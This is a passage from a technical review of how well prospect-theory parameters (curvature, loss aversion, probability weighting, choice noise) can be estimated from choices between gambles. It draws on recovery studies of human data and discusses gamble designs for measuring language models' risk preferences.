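*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) showed that, with a logit rule on values, a lower α can increase willingness to gamble when it should reduce it. In the paper's opening example, the chooser can take $5 for certain or a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise.

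Suppose the chooser uses the stated probabilities and φ is 1. At α = 0.815 the two options are equally good, so the chooser takes the gamble half the time. As α falls, the gamble becomes less attractive, and the predicted share of gamble choices falls to 36% at α = 0.55. It then rises to 42% at α = 0.25 and 47% at α = 0.1, although the sure $5 is still the better option at all these lower values. The share rises because strong curvature brings all values closer together (at α = 0.1, $60 has a value of 1.51 and $5 a value of 1.17), and as the difference in value between the options shrinks towards zero, the logit rule gives a probability closer to 50%.

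One choice probability can therefore correspond to two different curvatures. A chooser who takes this gamble 42% of the time could have an α of 0.25 or 0.74, even when φ is known to be 1. Apesteguia and Ballester divide the power function by its exponent, which moves the turning point from α = 0.55 to 0.25, but the reversal remains. They prove that it occurs whenever one gamble is riskier than the other and the model adds independent noise to either of the two standard kinds of utility function. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by moving the turning point closer to the point of indifference.

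They instead put the noise on the preference parameter. The chooser's risk aversion varies slightly from one choice to the next, but the chooser makes no errors. Greater average risk aversion then always lowers the predicted rate of risky choice. When they fitted both versions to choices by 253 people, estimated risk aversion (1 − α) was 0.66 with noise on the values and 0.75 with noise on the parameter. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. They read the lower figures, from the version with noise on the values, as underestimates.

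Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, disagreed. They accepted that a single choice is compatible with endless combinations of risk aversion and noise, but argued that a set of different choices can determine both. They plotted the log-likelihood for the same data and found a single peak. They then simulated 1,000 data sets with a true risk aversion of 0.661 and noise on the values, and the average estimate was also 0.661. They also did not accept that the lower of two estimates must be the biased one, since nobody knows the true value for the real participants.

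Their reply refutes the claim that the parameters are unidentifiable in general. Their simulations also show how much the noise assumption matters. When the noise was on the parameter and the true risk aversion was 0.752, the model with noise on the values estimated 0.676. In the reverse case, the model with noise on the parameter estimated 0.696 when the true value was 0.661. The correct model fit better each time, by 80 to 95 log-likelihood units, so a large data set can help a researcher choose between the two models, provided the researcher fits both.

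The reversal matters most when φ cannot adjust. *REDRUM* (Conte and Hey, 2026) argues that φ absorbs overall changes in the scale of value when the researcher estimates it jointly with curvature. Distortions can return if groups of gambles differ in scale and the researcher imposes one level of noise on all of them. Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 1, so it could not absorb even overall changes in scale.

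### Loss aversion, noise and weighting

The tie between φ and λ that Ge and colleagues ran into with their loss gambles takes one line to derive. If L is the weighted sum of w(p)(−x)^α over an option's losses, then V = −λL, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are

φ[V(A) − V(B)] = φλ[L(B) − L(A)].

The tie is exact for every weighting function and every α. *Theory as data compression* (2026) fits prospect theory to a mixture of gains-only and loss-only lotteries and leaves λ out of the model on the ground that such lotteries do not identify it.

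A mixed gamble breaks the tie with noise because it can put the chooser at a point of indifference, and that point does not depend on φ. Suppose a coin toss pays a gain G or costs a loss L, and the chooser finds it exactly as good as nothing. Then

λ · w⁻(0.5)/w⁺(0.5) = (G/L)^α,

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. As with Yee and Koh's coin tosses, an error in α carries over into λ. The weights add a second problem, because coin tosses determine λ only in combination with their ratio. With Tversky and Kahneman's medians, an even chance has a weight of 0.421 for a gain and 0.454 for a loss. A researcher who assumed the same weighting for both would turn their λ of 2.25 into 2.43.

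*Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting* (Babula and Park, 2025) shows how far such assumptions can move λ in real data. Seventy students each made 160 choices over two sessions, among gains, losses and mixed gambles, with real money at stake. Babula and Park fitted eight variants of prospect theory to each student's choices, varying the weighting function, whether gains and losses shared it, and the direction in which the model accumulates probabilities for losses.

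The direction of accumulation should not matter. If a gamble loses $100 with probability p and $20 otherwise, the usual model gives the $100 loss a weight of w(p). The alternative gives the $20 loss a weight of w(1 − p) and the $100 loss the remaining 1 − w(1 − p). The two models are equivalent as long as the weighting function for losses is flexible enough to fit 1 − w(1 − p) as well as w(p). Changing the direction should then change the weighting parameters for losses but not α or λ. The table shows the median λ.

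| Weighting function | Usual direction | Alternative direction |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, shared by gains and losses | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Two parameters, shared | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| One parameter, separate for gains and losses | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Two parameters, separate | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Only the most flexible variant, Prelec's two-parameter function with separate values for gains and losses, behaved as it should. With Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter function, the median λ nearly doubled, from 0.50 to 0.96, when only the direction changed. Curvature was steadier, with medians between 0.52 and 0.62 across all eight variants. The variants predicted choices about equally well, with median accuracies between 66% and 74%, so accuracy alone would be of little help in detecting that their values of λ differed.

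These results count against Stott's advice to prefer simple functions, at least for anyone who wants to interpret λ. If the weighting function is too rigid, its errors distort the other parameters. Extra flexibility also has drawbacks. The most flexible variant has six parameters, and individual students' values of λ still varied widely around its median. When two versions of the same theory agree on λ, this shows only that λ no longer depends on that one arbitrary decision. It could still be wrong for other reasons, and Babula and Park suspect that showing students the outcome of every gamble made them less averse to risk and loss.

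Separate curvatures for gains and losses also make λ depend on the unit of money. If the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 1 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.63 with payoffs in cents, even though the preferences are the same. *Estimating parametric loss aversion with prospect theory* (2019) states that to identify λ, a researcher must either make the value function symmetric or choose an amount at which to compare gains with losses. The paper averages over many such amounts and finds mild loss aversion among Ghanaian farmers.

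### How a ridge shows itself

Each of these trade-offs produces a ridge in the likelihood, along which a change in one parameter compensates for a change in another. A researcher can look for this ridge in three ways.

The most direct check is the profile likelihood, which plots the best achievable log-likelihood at each fixed value of one parameter. In loss-only data, the profile for λ is flat because any change in λ can be offset by a change in φ that keeps φλ the same. For the two problems from Olschewski and colleagues, the profile for α has a barely visible peak. Suppose the true values are α = 0.8 and φ = 0.12, and the chooser answers each problem 256 times. Moving α to 1.2 and refitting φ lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.02. The usual 95% interval excludes only values that lower the log-likelihood by 1.92 or more.

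The Fisher information matrix measures how steeply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak in every direction at once. For logit choices it is

I = Σ n_i P_i(1 − P_i) g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i lists how fast the log-odds in problem i change with each parameter. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the steepness along its main directions, and the standard error in each direction is one over the square root of the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of zero means that the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, and a very small one means that there is a ridge.

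Loss-only choices are the simplest case. Their log-odds are proportional to φλ, so a 1% increase in φ has exactly the same effect as a 1% increase in λ. In terms of ln φ and ln λ, all four entries of the matrix equal the same number S, and its eigenvalues are 2S and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to increasing φ and decreasing λ by the same proportion. More data increases S, but this eigenvalue remains zero.

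For the two problems from Olschewski and colleagues, written in terms of ln α and ln φ, the eigenvalues are about 4.5 and 0.00004 for each round of the two questions. With 256 rounds, the standard error is about 3% in the steep direction and a factor of tens of thousands in the other. The second figure is not literal, since the approximation breaks down at such distances, but α and φ clearly cannot be estimated separately from these two problems. This is because g points in almost the same direction for both, so the second question repeats the information in the first.

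The third sign is the expected correlation between the estimates, which comes from the inverse of the matrix. For these two problems it is −0.9999. Larger gamble sets weaken the trade-off but do not necessarily remove it. When Olschewski and colleagues simulated choices between 60 random pairs of lotteries, the estimates of α and φ had a correlation of −0.68 and a rank correlation of −0.90. The ordinary correlation is weaker because it measures how close the estimates lie to a straight line, and they lie along a curved ridge. A strong trade-off can therefore produce only a moderate correlation, so a scatter plot of the estimates is a better guide.

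The Fisher matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one peak, so it can miss other parameter values that fit. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, with φ fixed at 1, the matrix could show that a single choice share determines α fairly well around 0.74, but it would not show that 0.25 also fits. The matrix is also limited by the factor P(1 − P), which approaches zero when choices are nearly deterministic. For that reason, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* does not interpret λ when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices.

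The information a gamble set provides also depends on who is choosing. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, plotted how fast choice probabilities change as α and γ change. With φ at 0.5, the probabilities barely moved while α was below 0.5 and moved steeply above it. Estimates of the weighting parameter γ were also more precise when α was high, because a low α compresses the value of prizes and so reduces the effect of any change in their weights. For example, if a change in γ raises the weight on a $100 prize from 0.4 to 0.5, with φ still at 0.5, the log-odds change by 2.0 at α = 0.8 but by only 0.13 at α = 0.2. The same gambles can therefore give a usable estimate of γ for one language model and almost no information about it for another with a lower α.

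## What recovery tests on human gambles found

Trade-offs between parameters matter only if they are large for the gambles that researchers use. Psychologists have run recovery tests to check whether they are, and the results are the main evidence that the parameters trade off too strongly to be interpreted one at a time.

### Curvature and the choice of gambles

Sloman and colleagues plotted how choice probabilities respond to α and γ, and also simulated how this affects estimates. They drew 200 choice problems at random from a pool of 1,000. Each gamble paid one prize or nothing, and the larger prize always had the lower probability. They simulated 100 choosers at each of three α values (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) and estimated α by maximum likelihood, with γ and φ fixed at 0.5. The estimates were closest to the true value when α was 0.8 and most scattered when it was 0.2.

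For example, suppose option A pays $40 with a 90% chance and option B pays $100 with a 40% chance. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the predicted share of A choices from 32% to 11%. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the share only from 57% to 58%, a change that would take thousands of answers to detect.

Some of the difficulty comes from holding φ at 0.5. At an α of 0.2, a $100 prize has a value of 2.5, so this chooser would take $100 over nothing only 78% of the time. Few real people would choose that carelessly, and a higher φ would make a low α easier to estimate. But a researcher with real data doesn't know φ and must estimate it too, which makes α harder to estimate because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Stott's median α was 0.19, so low values do occur in practice.

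Sloman and colleagues then tried to improve the gamble set by picking the 200 problems whose choice probabilities respond most to α between 0.1 and 0.3. The estimates of α became less scattered for choosers whose true α was 0.2 and especially 0.5, but slightly more scattered for those at 0.8. The pool apparently contained no problem that responded most strongly at 0.2 itself. A similar attempt for γ produced a clear improvement only when the true γ was 0.2.

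A gamble set can therefore be good for one chooser and poor for another. Broomell and Bhatia (2014), in *Parameter Recovery for Decision Modeling Using Choice Data*, had earlier developed a score for how well a set discriminates between prospect-theory parameters. Sloman and colleagues object that such a score treats discrimination as a fixed property of the set. Still, according to Olschewski and colleagues, Broomell and Bhatia found that sets built by rules of thumb estimated the parameters no better than random ones, so a set shouldn't be trusted just because other researchers have used it. A typical rule of thumb is to leave out problems in which one gamble is plainly better. This removes some useless problems but doesn't ensure that the rest distinguish an α of 0.6 from an α of 0.8.

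### Choice sensitivity

Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that strong correlations between parameter estimates are especially likely in any model that combines a value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They showed such correlations in prospect theory and in well-known models of categorization and memory. In their simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups or links between a parameter and an outside measure. For example, if one group's true α is lower than another's, the fit may assign part of the difference to φ, leaving a difference in estimated α that is too small to detect.

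Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that changing how noise is modeled reduces the problem. One option is to let the preference parameters vary from choice to choice, as Apesteguia and Ballester proposed. Another is to assume a constant error, where the chooser picks the worse option with the same small probability however close the two values are. With a constant error, the scale of the values doesn't matter, so the model no longer needs φ, the parameter that α trades off against.

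Assuming a constant error has its own drawback, because each choice then shows only which side of a threshold α lies on. Someone who uses the stated probabilities and prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss for $100 has an α below 0.76, but asking the same question a thousand times would not show how far below. The assumption is also probably false for anyone who wavers more when the options are close.

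### Loss aversion with a λ of 1

Tversky and Kahneman's theory allows one exponent for gains and another for losses. In *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) combined a recovery study with an analysis of real choices. They found that separate exponents make λ an unreliable measure of loss aversion, because without constraints on the parameters, prospect theory can produce loss aversion even when λ contributes nothing to it.

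If the exponent is α⁺ for gains and α⁻ for losses, a loss of x dollars weighs λ·x^(α⁻ − α⁺) times as much as an equal gain. If λ is 1, α⁺ is 0.80 and α⁻ is 0.95, losing $20 weighs 1.6 times as much as winning $20, and losing $100 weighs twice as much as winning $100. This chooser would look loss-averse even though its λ is 1. A chooser with equal exponents and a λ of 1.8 would behave much the same at these stakes.

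When the exponents for gains and losses differ and payoffs are in dollars, λ is the weight of a $1 loss relative to a $1 gain. If the gambles run from $20 to $100, the fit has to extrapolate down to $1, and a small error in either exponent changes the estimate of λ considerably. Forcing the two exponents to be equal avoids this, but if the chooser's exponents really do differ, the estimate of λ will also reflect that difference.

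### Accepting or rejecting a coin toss

A popular way to measure λ avoids most of these complications. The participant sees a series of coin tosses, each with a possible gain G and loss L, and accepts or rejects each one. Walasek and Stewart (2021), in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, list 15 studies that used this method, with between 36 and 512 tosses per participant.

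They tested a deliberately simple version of prospect theory, in which α is 1 and gains and losses have the same weighting:

log-odds of accepting = b + φ · w(0.5) · (G − λL).

The bias, b, is a tendency to accept or reject gambles regardless of the amounts, similar to the one *Developmental trajectories* found in language models. The formula is an ordinary logistic regression, and λ is the coefficient on losses divided by the coefficient on gains, with the sign reversed.

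In Walasek and Stewart's first simulation, choosers faced all 100 combinations of gains and losses from $2 to $20 in steps of $2. The simulation covered 6,586 combinations of true parameter values, with 50 simulated experiments for each. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. The estimates of λ and b were strongly correlated.

Two imaginary people show how the trade-off arises. Anna accepts a toss if the gain is at least 1.5 times the loss, so her λ is 1.5 and she has no bias. Ben weighs gains and losses equally but accepts only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least $5, so his λ is 1 and his bias is negative. If both are offered the 64 tosses with gains and losses from $6 to $20 in steps of $2, Anna accepts 16, Ben accepts 15, and they disagree about only three. Only Anna would risk $6 to win $10 or $8 to win $12, and only Ben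 would risk $14 to win $20. If either of them chooses inconsistently on those three tosses, it is hard to tell them apart from their choices.

Walasek and Stewart used the same 64 tosses in their second simulation. They took the true parameter values from the median estimates in an earlier experiment and simulated 50 identical participants. The interquartile range in the table is the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates. The true share of tosses accepted was calculated from their parameter values, not taken from their paper.

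| Quantity | True value | Interquartile range, 64 choices |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Sensitivity, φ · w(0.5) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Bias, b | 0.22 | 2.90 |
| Share of tosses accepted | about 0.32 | 0.04 |

Relative to its size, λ is easier to estimate here than sensitivity or bias. The share of accepted tosses is far easier to estimate than any of the three, and Walasek and Stewart advise counting acceptances instead when using this task. They also note that the count does not apply to tosses with a different range of gains and losses.

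The interquartile range for λ fell to 0.15 with 128 choices and to 0.07 with 640. This is roughly how sampling error shrinks as choices are added, so λ is identifiable in this task, but a small set of choices provides too little information to estimate it precisely. Walasek and Stewart still call attempts to estimate an individual's λ futile, which is too strong for this chooser, because with 640 choices a λ of 1.26 would be about five standard errors from 1. With 64 choices, however, the gap is less than two standard errors, and few people will complete 640 coin-toss gambles.

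Averages over many people are much more reliable than estimates for single participants. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the mean of 50 has a standard error of about 0.02. But averaging doesn't reduce the error from a wrong assumption that pushes every estimate in the same direction.

Walasek and Stewart also simulated studies that correlate λ with another variable. A well-known brain-imaging study of 16 people had reported a correlation of 0.85 between λ and a neural measure of loss aversion. When they simulated samples of 15 to 35 people with a true correlation of 0.65, the median recovered correlation was 0.10. This drop is surprisingly large, because errors of the size they found at a λ of 2.25 should reduce 0.65 only to a little under 0.6. Much larger errors at other values of λ, or something in the resampling, would have to explain the rest. The correlation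 certainly shrinks, but probably by less than this simulation suggests.

Leaving b out of the model, as many studies do, would make the estimates of λ steadier. But when Walasek and Stewart tried this on real participants, the fit became significantly worse for 15 to 48% of them, depending on the experiment. Without b, the reluctance to gamble of someone like Ben is counted as loss aversion. They argue that a different noise rule would not help either, because λ depends on the slope of the line that separates accepted from rejected tosses, and the data barely determine that slope. The constant error that Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues recommend therefore addresses the trade-off between φ and α but not the one that affects λ.

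Real data support the point about bias. Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, estimated λ in four ways for 686 people from ten data sets, who had chosen between even-chance mixed gambles and a sure zero. The typical λ in each data set did not differ significantly between methods, but the individual values and the proportion of people classified as loss-averse did.

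Two of the four methods were logistic regression and maximum-likelihood prospect theory with α fixed at 1. Their individual estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.69. Both models are linear, and their formulas are the same except that the regression includes an intercept, the bias b. Apart from the limits on the prospect-theory search, only the intercept could have reordered people so much, although Abburu and colleagues suggest that the regression's linear form may be partly responsible. Including b changed people's ranks far more than switching from maximum likelihood to a Bayesian fit of the same formula, which hardly changed them (the correlation was 0.995).

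### Estimates that stay the same

One argument for the parameters is that people get similar values when tested again. Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, fitted prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart. All the parameters correlated across the sessions, particularly in simpler versions of the theory. Individual estimates also predicted people's choices better than one fixed set of parameters for everyone. The estimates evidently reflect something about each person that lasts at least a week.

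Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the time stability of prospect theory preferences*, estimated parameters for 86 people twice, a month apart. The parameters were remarkably stable for the group as a whole but changed significantly for about a third of the individuals. They warned that comparing parameters one by one can be misleading, since quite different combinations can describe almost the same preferences. A person's α and λ could both change between sessions even if the person kept choosing in the same way.

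The opposite mistake, trusting an estimate because it is stable, is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher gives Ben coin tosses with losses of about $5 and fits a model without a bias term. Ben is indifferent when the gain is about $10, so his λ comes out at 2. The estimate will be the same next week and next year, because Ben's habit and the researcher's error are both constant. High test-retest reliability rules out pure noise, but the researcher may still have attributed the behaviour to the wrong parameter. The same doubt applies to the greater stability of simpler versions, since fixing one parameter can steady the others even if it is fixed at the wrong value.

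### Estimates that change with the gambles

A harder test is to estimate the same person's parameters from different gambles. Stewart, Canic and Mullett (2019) did this in *On the futility of estimating utility functions*. According to Walasek and Stewart, the 2019 study randomly divided a set of choices into two parts, and the parameters estimated from one part correlated poorly with those estimated from the other. An estimate that doesn't carry over to other gambles from the same collection is unlikely to carry over to an investment or an insurance policy. Ballard and colleagues found the same weakness in models of choices over time.

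Ordinary noise could explain a low correlation between estimates from random halves of the choices. Each half contains fewer choices, and if the likelihood has a ridge, the two estimates can fall at different points along it. In that case the parameters are real but poorly estimated, and more choices would make the two estimates agree more closely.

The other explanation is that the model is wrong, which more data can't fix. Suppose a researcher fits the model without a bias to Ben's choices on two gamble sets. With losses of about $5, his λ is 2. With losses of about $50, he is indifferent when the gain is $55, so his λ is 1.1. More choices would only make the researcher more certain of both numbers. The first estimate also predicts the second set badly, since it implies that Ben would refuse to risk $50 to win $90, a bet he would gladly take. This is the most damaging argument against the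 parameters, because a recovery test on either gamble set could look perfect. The simulated choosers would have no bias, so the fit would return the λ that the researcher put in.

Published replies have dealt mainly with a related claim. In 2015, Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses in the accept-or-reject task and reported that loss aversion could disappear or even reverse. They took this as support for decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have seen. André and de Langhe replied in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* (2021) that the original study had estimated λ from different lotteries in each condition. When they analysed only the lotteries shared by all conditions, the effect disappeared.

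Walasek, Mullett and Stewart defended the link with decision by sampling, and André and de Langhe replied in *How (Not) To Test Theory With Data* that researchers should look for results that only the theory being tested predicts. The two sides largely agree, however, that λ estimates depend on the lotteries, because the same people's λ can appear to change when the lotteries change. André and de Langhe use this to show that the 2015 experiment was invalid, and Walasek and Stewart cite it as a reason to give everyone the same choices.

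That rule makes comparisons between people fairer, but it doesn't make the common estimates correct. Anna and Ben could respond to the same 64 tosses and get similar values of λ for different reasons. The rule would also exclude adaptive methods, which choose each question based on earlier answers and are among the main proposals for separating the parameters.

Stewart and colleagues' sceptical conclusion and Glöckner and Pachur's finding that estimating parameters for each person improves predictions can both be right. A set of parameters may predict well together because errors in one offset errors in another, even though each parameter's estimate depends heavily on the gambles.

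### What a simulated chooser cannot show

Walasek and Stewart's simulated choosers followed prospect theory exactly, so human psychology can't explain the errors in their estimated parameters. This makes the results convincing, at least for the sensitivities and numbers of choices simulated, but no such test can show whether real people have a loss-aversion parameter (λ) at all.

In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated choosers that did not follow prospect theory but used heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the information. The minimax heuristic, for example, ignores probabilities and picks the option with the better worst outcome. When Pachur and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices, they found distinct and interpretable sets of parameters for the different heuristics.

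A minimax chooser picks the option with the best worst outcome, so it would take a sure $1 over a 99% chance of $100, which could pay nothing. With α at 0.88, prospect theory can reproduce this choice only if it gives a 99% chance a weight below 0.018. A researcher would naturally describe this chooser as extremely pessimistic about probabilities, even though it ignores them.

Pachur and colleagues regard this as a strength. Their simulations suggest that the pattern of parameters can help to detect which heuristic someone is using, so the estimates are informative even when the theory is wrong about how people choose. This is a reasonable defence of prospect theory as a descriptive tool, but it is less useful to someone who wants to read α as the rate at which money loses its appeal, because the same α might summarise a rule that has nothing to do with the appeal of money.

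### Which parameters recover best

These studies used different gambles and different versions of the theory, so the parameters can't be ranked exactly. For designs like those given to people, curvature (α) usually recovers best. In Babula and Park's real data, it also varied much less than loss aversion (λ) across variants of the theory. The shape of the weighting function (γ) probably comes next, though its precision depends on α. Estimates of λ are less dependable for individuals, and estimates of choice sensitivity are usually worse still.

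Recovery of the elevation (δ) varies most with the design, because of its tie with α in gambles that pay one prize or nothing.

| Parameter | Conditions that help | Conditions that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| α | True value above about 0.5; wide range of payoffs | Low true value; similar stakes throughout, with φ unknown |
| γ | High α; probabilities from small to large | Low α, which compresses the differences between prizes |
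| λ | Mixed gambles with varied sizes and ratios of gain to loss; equal exponents for gains and losses | No mixed gambles; an unmodelled bias for or against gambling |
| φ | Moderately consistent choices; α known or well estimated | Nearly random or nearly deterministic choices |
| δ | Two different non-zero payoffs in many gambles | One prize or nothing in every gamble |

The order can change when a researcher fixes some parameters. With α set to 1, estimates of λ from Walasek and Stewart's 64 tosses fell within about 0.1 of the true value half the time. Estimating α from the same tosses makes the estimate of λ less precise, because any error in α carries over into λ, as it does with Yee and Koh's coin tosses.

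## The case that better gambles and estimation can separate the parameters

Most of the failures in the human recovery tests have known causes, such as unsuitable gambles and too few choices. The third view is that researchers can remove these causes with better gambles and estimation. Several remedies work well in simulations, though each adds assumptions. Researchers also designed them for people, who tire after a hundred questions or so, and not all of them suit a language model that can answer thousands.

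### Measuring value without knowing the weights

The most direct way to separate curvature from weighting is to ask questions in which the weights cancel. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a trade-off method that does this. The chooser always compares two gambles, never a gamble with a sure amount.

The researcher fixes a probability p, two reference amounts r and R (with r smaller than R), and a starting amount x₀ larger than both. The first task is to find the amount x₁ at which two gambles are equally good: one pays x₁ with probability p and otherwise r, and the other pays x₀ with probability p and otherwise R. Under prospect theory, this means that

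w(p)[v(x₁) − v(x₀)] = [1 − w(p)][v(R) − v(r)].

The second question replaces x₀ with x₁ and looks for x₂. The right-hand side has not changed, so

v(x₂) − v(x₁) = v(x₁) − v(x₀).

The weight has dropped out. Each further question adds another amount, and the amounts are equally spaced in value whatever w(p) may be.

The table shows how four choosers answered questions about a coin toss, with r = $36, R = $64 and x₀ = $100.

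| α | Weight of a 50% chance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $144 | $196 | $256 | $324 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | $169 | $256 | $361 | $484 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $128 | $156 | $184 | $212 |
| 1 | 0.4 | $142 | $184 | $226 | $268 |

A lower weight makes the steps larger, but only curvature makes each step larger than the last. Solving x₂^α − x₁^α = x₁^α − x₀^α gives α = 0.5 for both choosers in the first two rows. The size of the first step then gives the weight, because (1 − w)/w = (x₁^α − x₀^α)/(R^α − r^α). In the second row this ratio is 3/2, so w is 0.4.

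Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on imaginary medical operations, where the outcomes were years of life, and on imaginary investments. They expressed each answer as a fraction of the range from x₀ to x₄, so x₂ would be 0.5 for someone with linear values. The average x₂ was 0.458 for years of life and 0.475 for money, a difference small enough to be chance. The same people also gave certainty equivalents for coin tosses over the same range, and the corresponding averages were 0.392 and 0.462. A researcher who had only the certainty equivalents and ignored probability weighting would have concluded that the value function is much more curved for years of life. The trade-off answers suggest that the curvature is similar and that people's extra caution about their lives has another source, such as the weights.

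The method is sensitive to errors in short sequences. If the chooser in the first row answers $190 instead of $196 for x₂, the α calculated from the first three amounts is 0.86 instead of 0.5. The same $6 error in x₄ has a smaller effect, giving an α of 0.58 when calculated from x₀, x₂ and x₄. A sequence therefore needs to cover a wide range, but errors accumulate because each question uses the previous answer. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the ninth answer would have about three times the error of the first. They also found that 16 of 81 participants simply added the same amount each time, which gives an α of 1 even if the participant was only following an easy rule.

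This method suits language models well. Instead of asking the model to name x₁, the researcher can offer a range of amounts and find the one at which it picks each gamble half the time. That point does not depend on φ, and with hundreds of answers per amount the error can be small. The researcher has to alternate the order of the two gambles, because a preference for whichever comes first would shift the point. The method assumes that w(p) stays the same along the sequence, which is plausible when neither the probability nor its wording changes. The researcher can test this assumption with a second pair of reference amounts, which should produce the same spacing in value. The method does not measure λ, because the amounts in a sequence must be all gains or all losses.

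### Gambles that plausible choosers disagree about

Most studies, including those of language models, offer fixed pairs of options and do not search for points of indifference. Many such pairs are uninformative. Someone who uses the stated probabilities will prefer a sure $50 to a 10% chance of $100 unless α is above 3.3, so the choice gives almost no information about α, and an occasional choice of the gamble looks like noise. If the gamble is instead a 50% chance of $120, the preferred option changes at α = 0.79, so the choice helps to show whether the chooser's α is above or below that value.

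Olschewski and colleagues built a "switching" set of 60 pairs on this principle. In every pair, the preferred option changes at some α between 0.2 and 2.8. They compared this set with 60 random pairs and with a set of 60 from several earlier studies that leaves out pairs where one gamble is plainly better. The simulated choosers had an α of 0.8 or 1.2 and picked the option they preferred about 80% of the time.

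| 60 choices from | Average error in α | Estimates of α wrong by more than 0.2 | Average error in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 46% | 72% | 447% |
| The established set | 21% | 42% | 168% |
| The switching set | 12% | 17% | 76% |

An error of more than 0.2 is enough to make a risk-averse chooser look risk-seeking. With 180 choices from the switching set, the average error in α fell to about 5%, which the other two sets could not match with any realistic number of choices. This is strong evidence that the gambles caused part of the trouble in the human studies.

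The simulations also compared 60 different pairs with 15 pairs asked four times each. The different pairs did as well or better on every measure, even for φ, where one might expect repetition to help. Their advantage became trivial as the number of choices grew. New gambles are as easy to give a language model as repeated ones, so a researcher collecting 8,960 choices, as Wang and colleagues did per condition, could ask about thousands of different pairs instead of 35.

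These choosers used the stated probabilities, and the fitted model had no weighting function. Olschewski and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit on the accuracy to expect from prospect theory. A set of gambles that is excellent for estimating α and φ could still fail to separate α from δ.

*Theory as data compression* tests whether a gamble set can separate value curvature from probability weighting. It simulates two kinds of chooser: one has curved values and uses the stated probabilities, and the other has linear values and Prelec's one-parameter weighting function. Each gives noisy certainty equivalents for 50 gambles, and the paper measures how often a statistical criterion identifies which kind of chooser produced them.

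The table includes two of the criteria. Cross-validation fits each model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. Minimum description length rewards fit but penalizes a model for the range of answers it could have fitted with those gambles. The balanced design has payoffs from 0 to 1 and probabilities from 10% to 90%. The second design narrows the payoffs to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the third narrows the probabilities to between 32% and 42%.

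| Design | True explanation | Cross-validation correct | Minimum description length correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Curvature | 97% | 95% |
| Balanced | Weighting | 97% | over 99% |
| Narrow payoffs | Curvature | 56% | 99% |
| Narrow payoffs | Weighting | 97% | 94% |
| Narrow probabilities | Curvature | 99% | 96% |
| Narrow probabilities | Weighting | 49% | over 99% |

When payoffs span a narrow range, α hardly affects the certainty equivalents, so noise makes its estimate unstable and the true curvature model predicts new answers badly. The weighting model is wrong, but its estimate is more stable and it often predicts better. If the gambles vary much more in their probabilities than in their payoffs, or the reverse, good predictions for held-out gambles are therefore weak evidence about whether a chooser's caution comes from weighting or curvature.

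The penalty depends only on the models and the gambles, so a researcher can compute it before questioning a language model and change the gambles if the set is lopsided. But the simulations used a fixed amount of noise, and identifying the right model is easier than estimating its parameters. The criteria can also disagree on real answers. When the paper reanalysed certainty equivalents from 179 people, minimum description length most often selected a model with γ alone (86 people), while cross-validation most often selected the fullest version of prospect theory (78 people).

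### Choosing each gamble from earlier answers

An adaptive design selects gambles for each chooser, whereas a fixed set has to work for all of them. The two problems in an earlier example could barely distinguish a chooser with α = 0.8 and φ = 0.12 from one with α = 1.2 and φ = 0.0188. But suppose payoffs are measured in dollars and the choice is between $500 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000. The first chooser takes the gamble 10% of the time and the second takes it 99% of the time, so a few answers are enough to tell them apart.

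An adaptive algorithm searches for such questions. *Knowing what to know*, a study of how these algorithms depend on their starting assumptions, describes the following cycle.

1. Start with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each combination of parameter values is before any data.
2. For every candidate gamble, calculate how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty.
3. Present the best candidate, and record one answer or a block of answers.
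4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and use the result as the prior for the next round.

For a two-option question, the expected reduction in uncertainty is H(P̄) − mean of H(P), where P is the choice probability under each parameter combination, P̄ is the average of those probabilities, and

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

If the two choosers above are equally plausible, a question that perfectly distinguished them would provide 1 bit. The choice between $500 and a toss for $1,000 provides 0.73 bits. The same choice with $50 and $100 provides 0.02 bits, because the two choosers' predicted shares are then close, at 41% and 58%.

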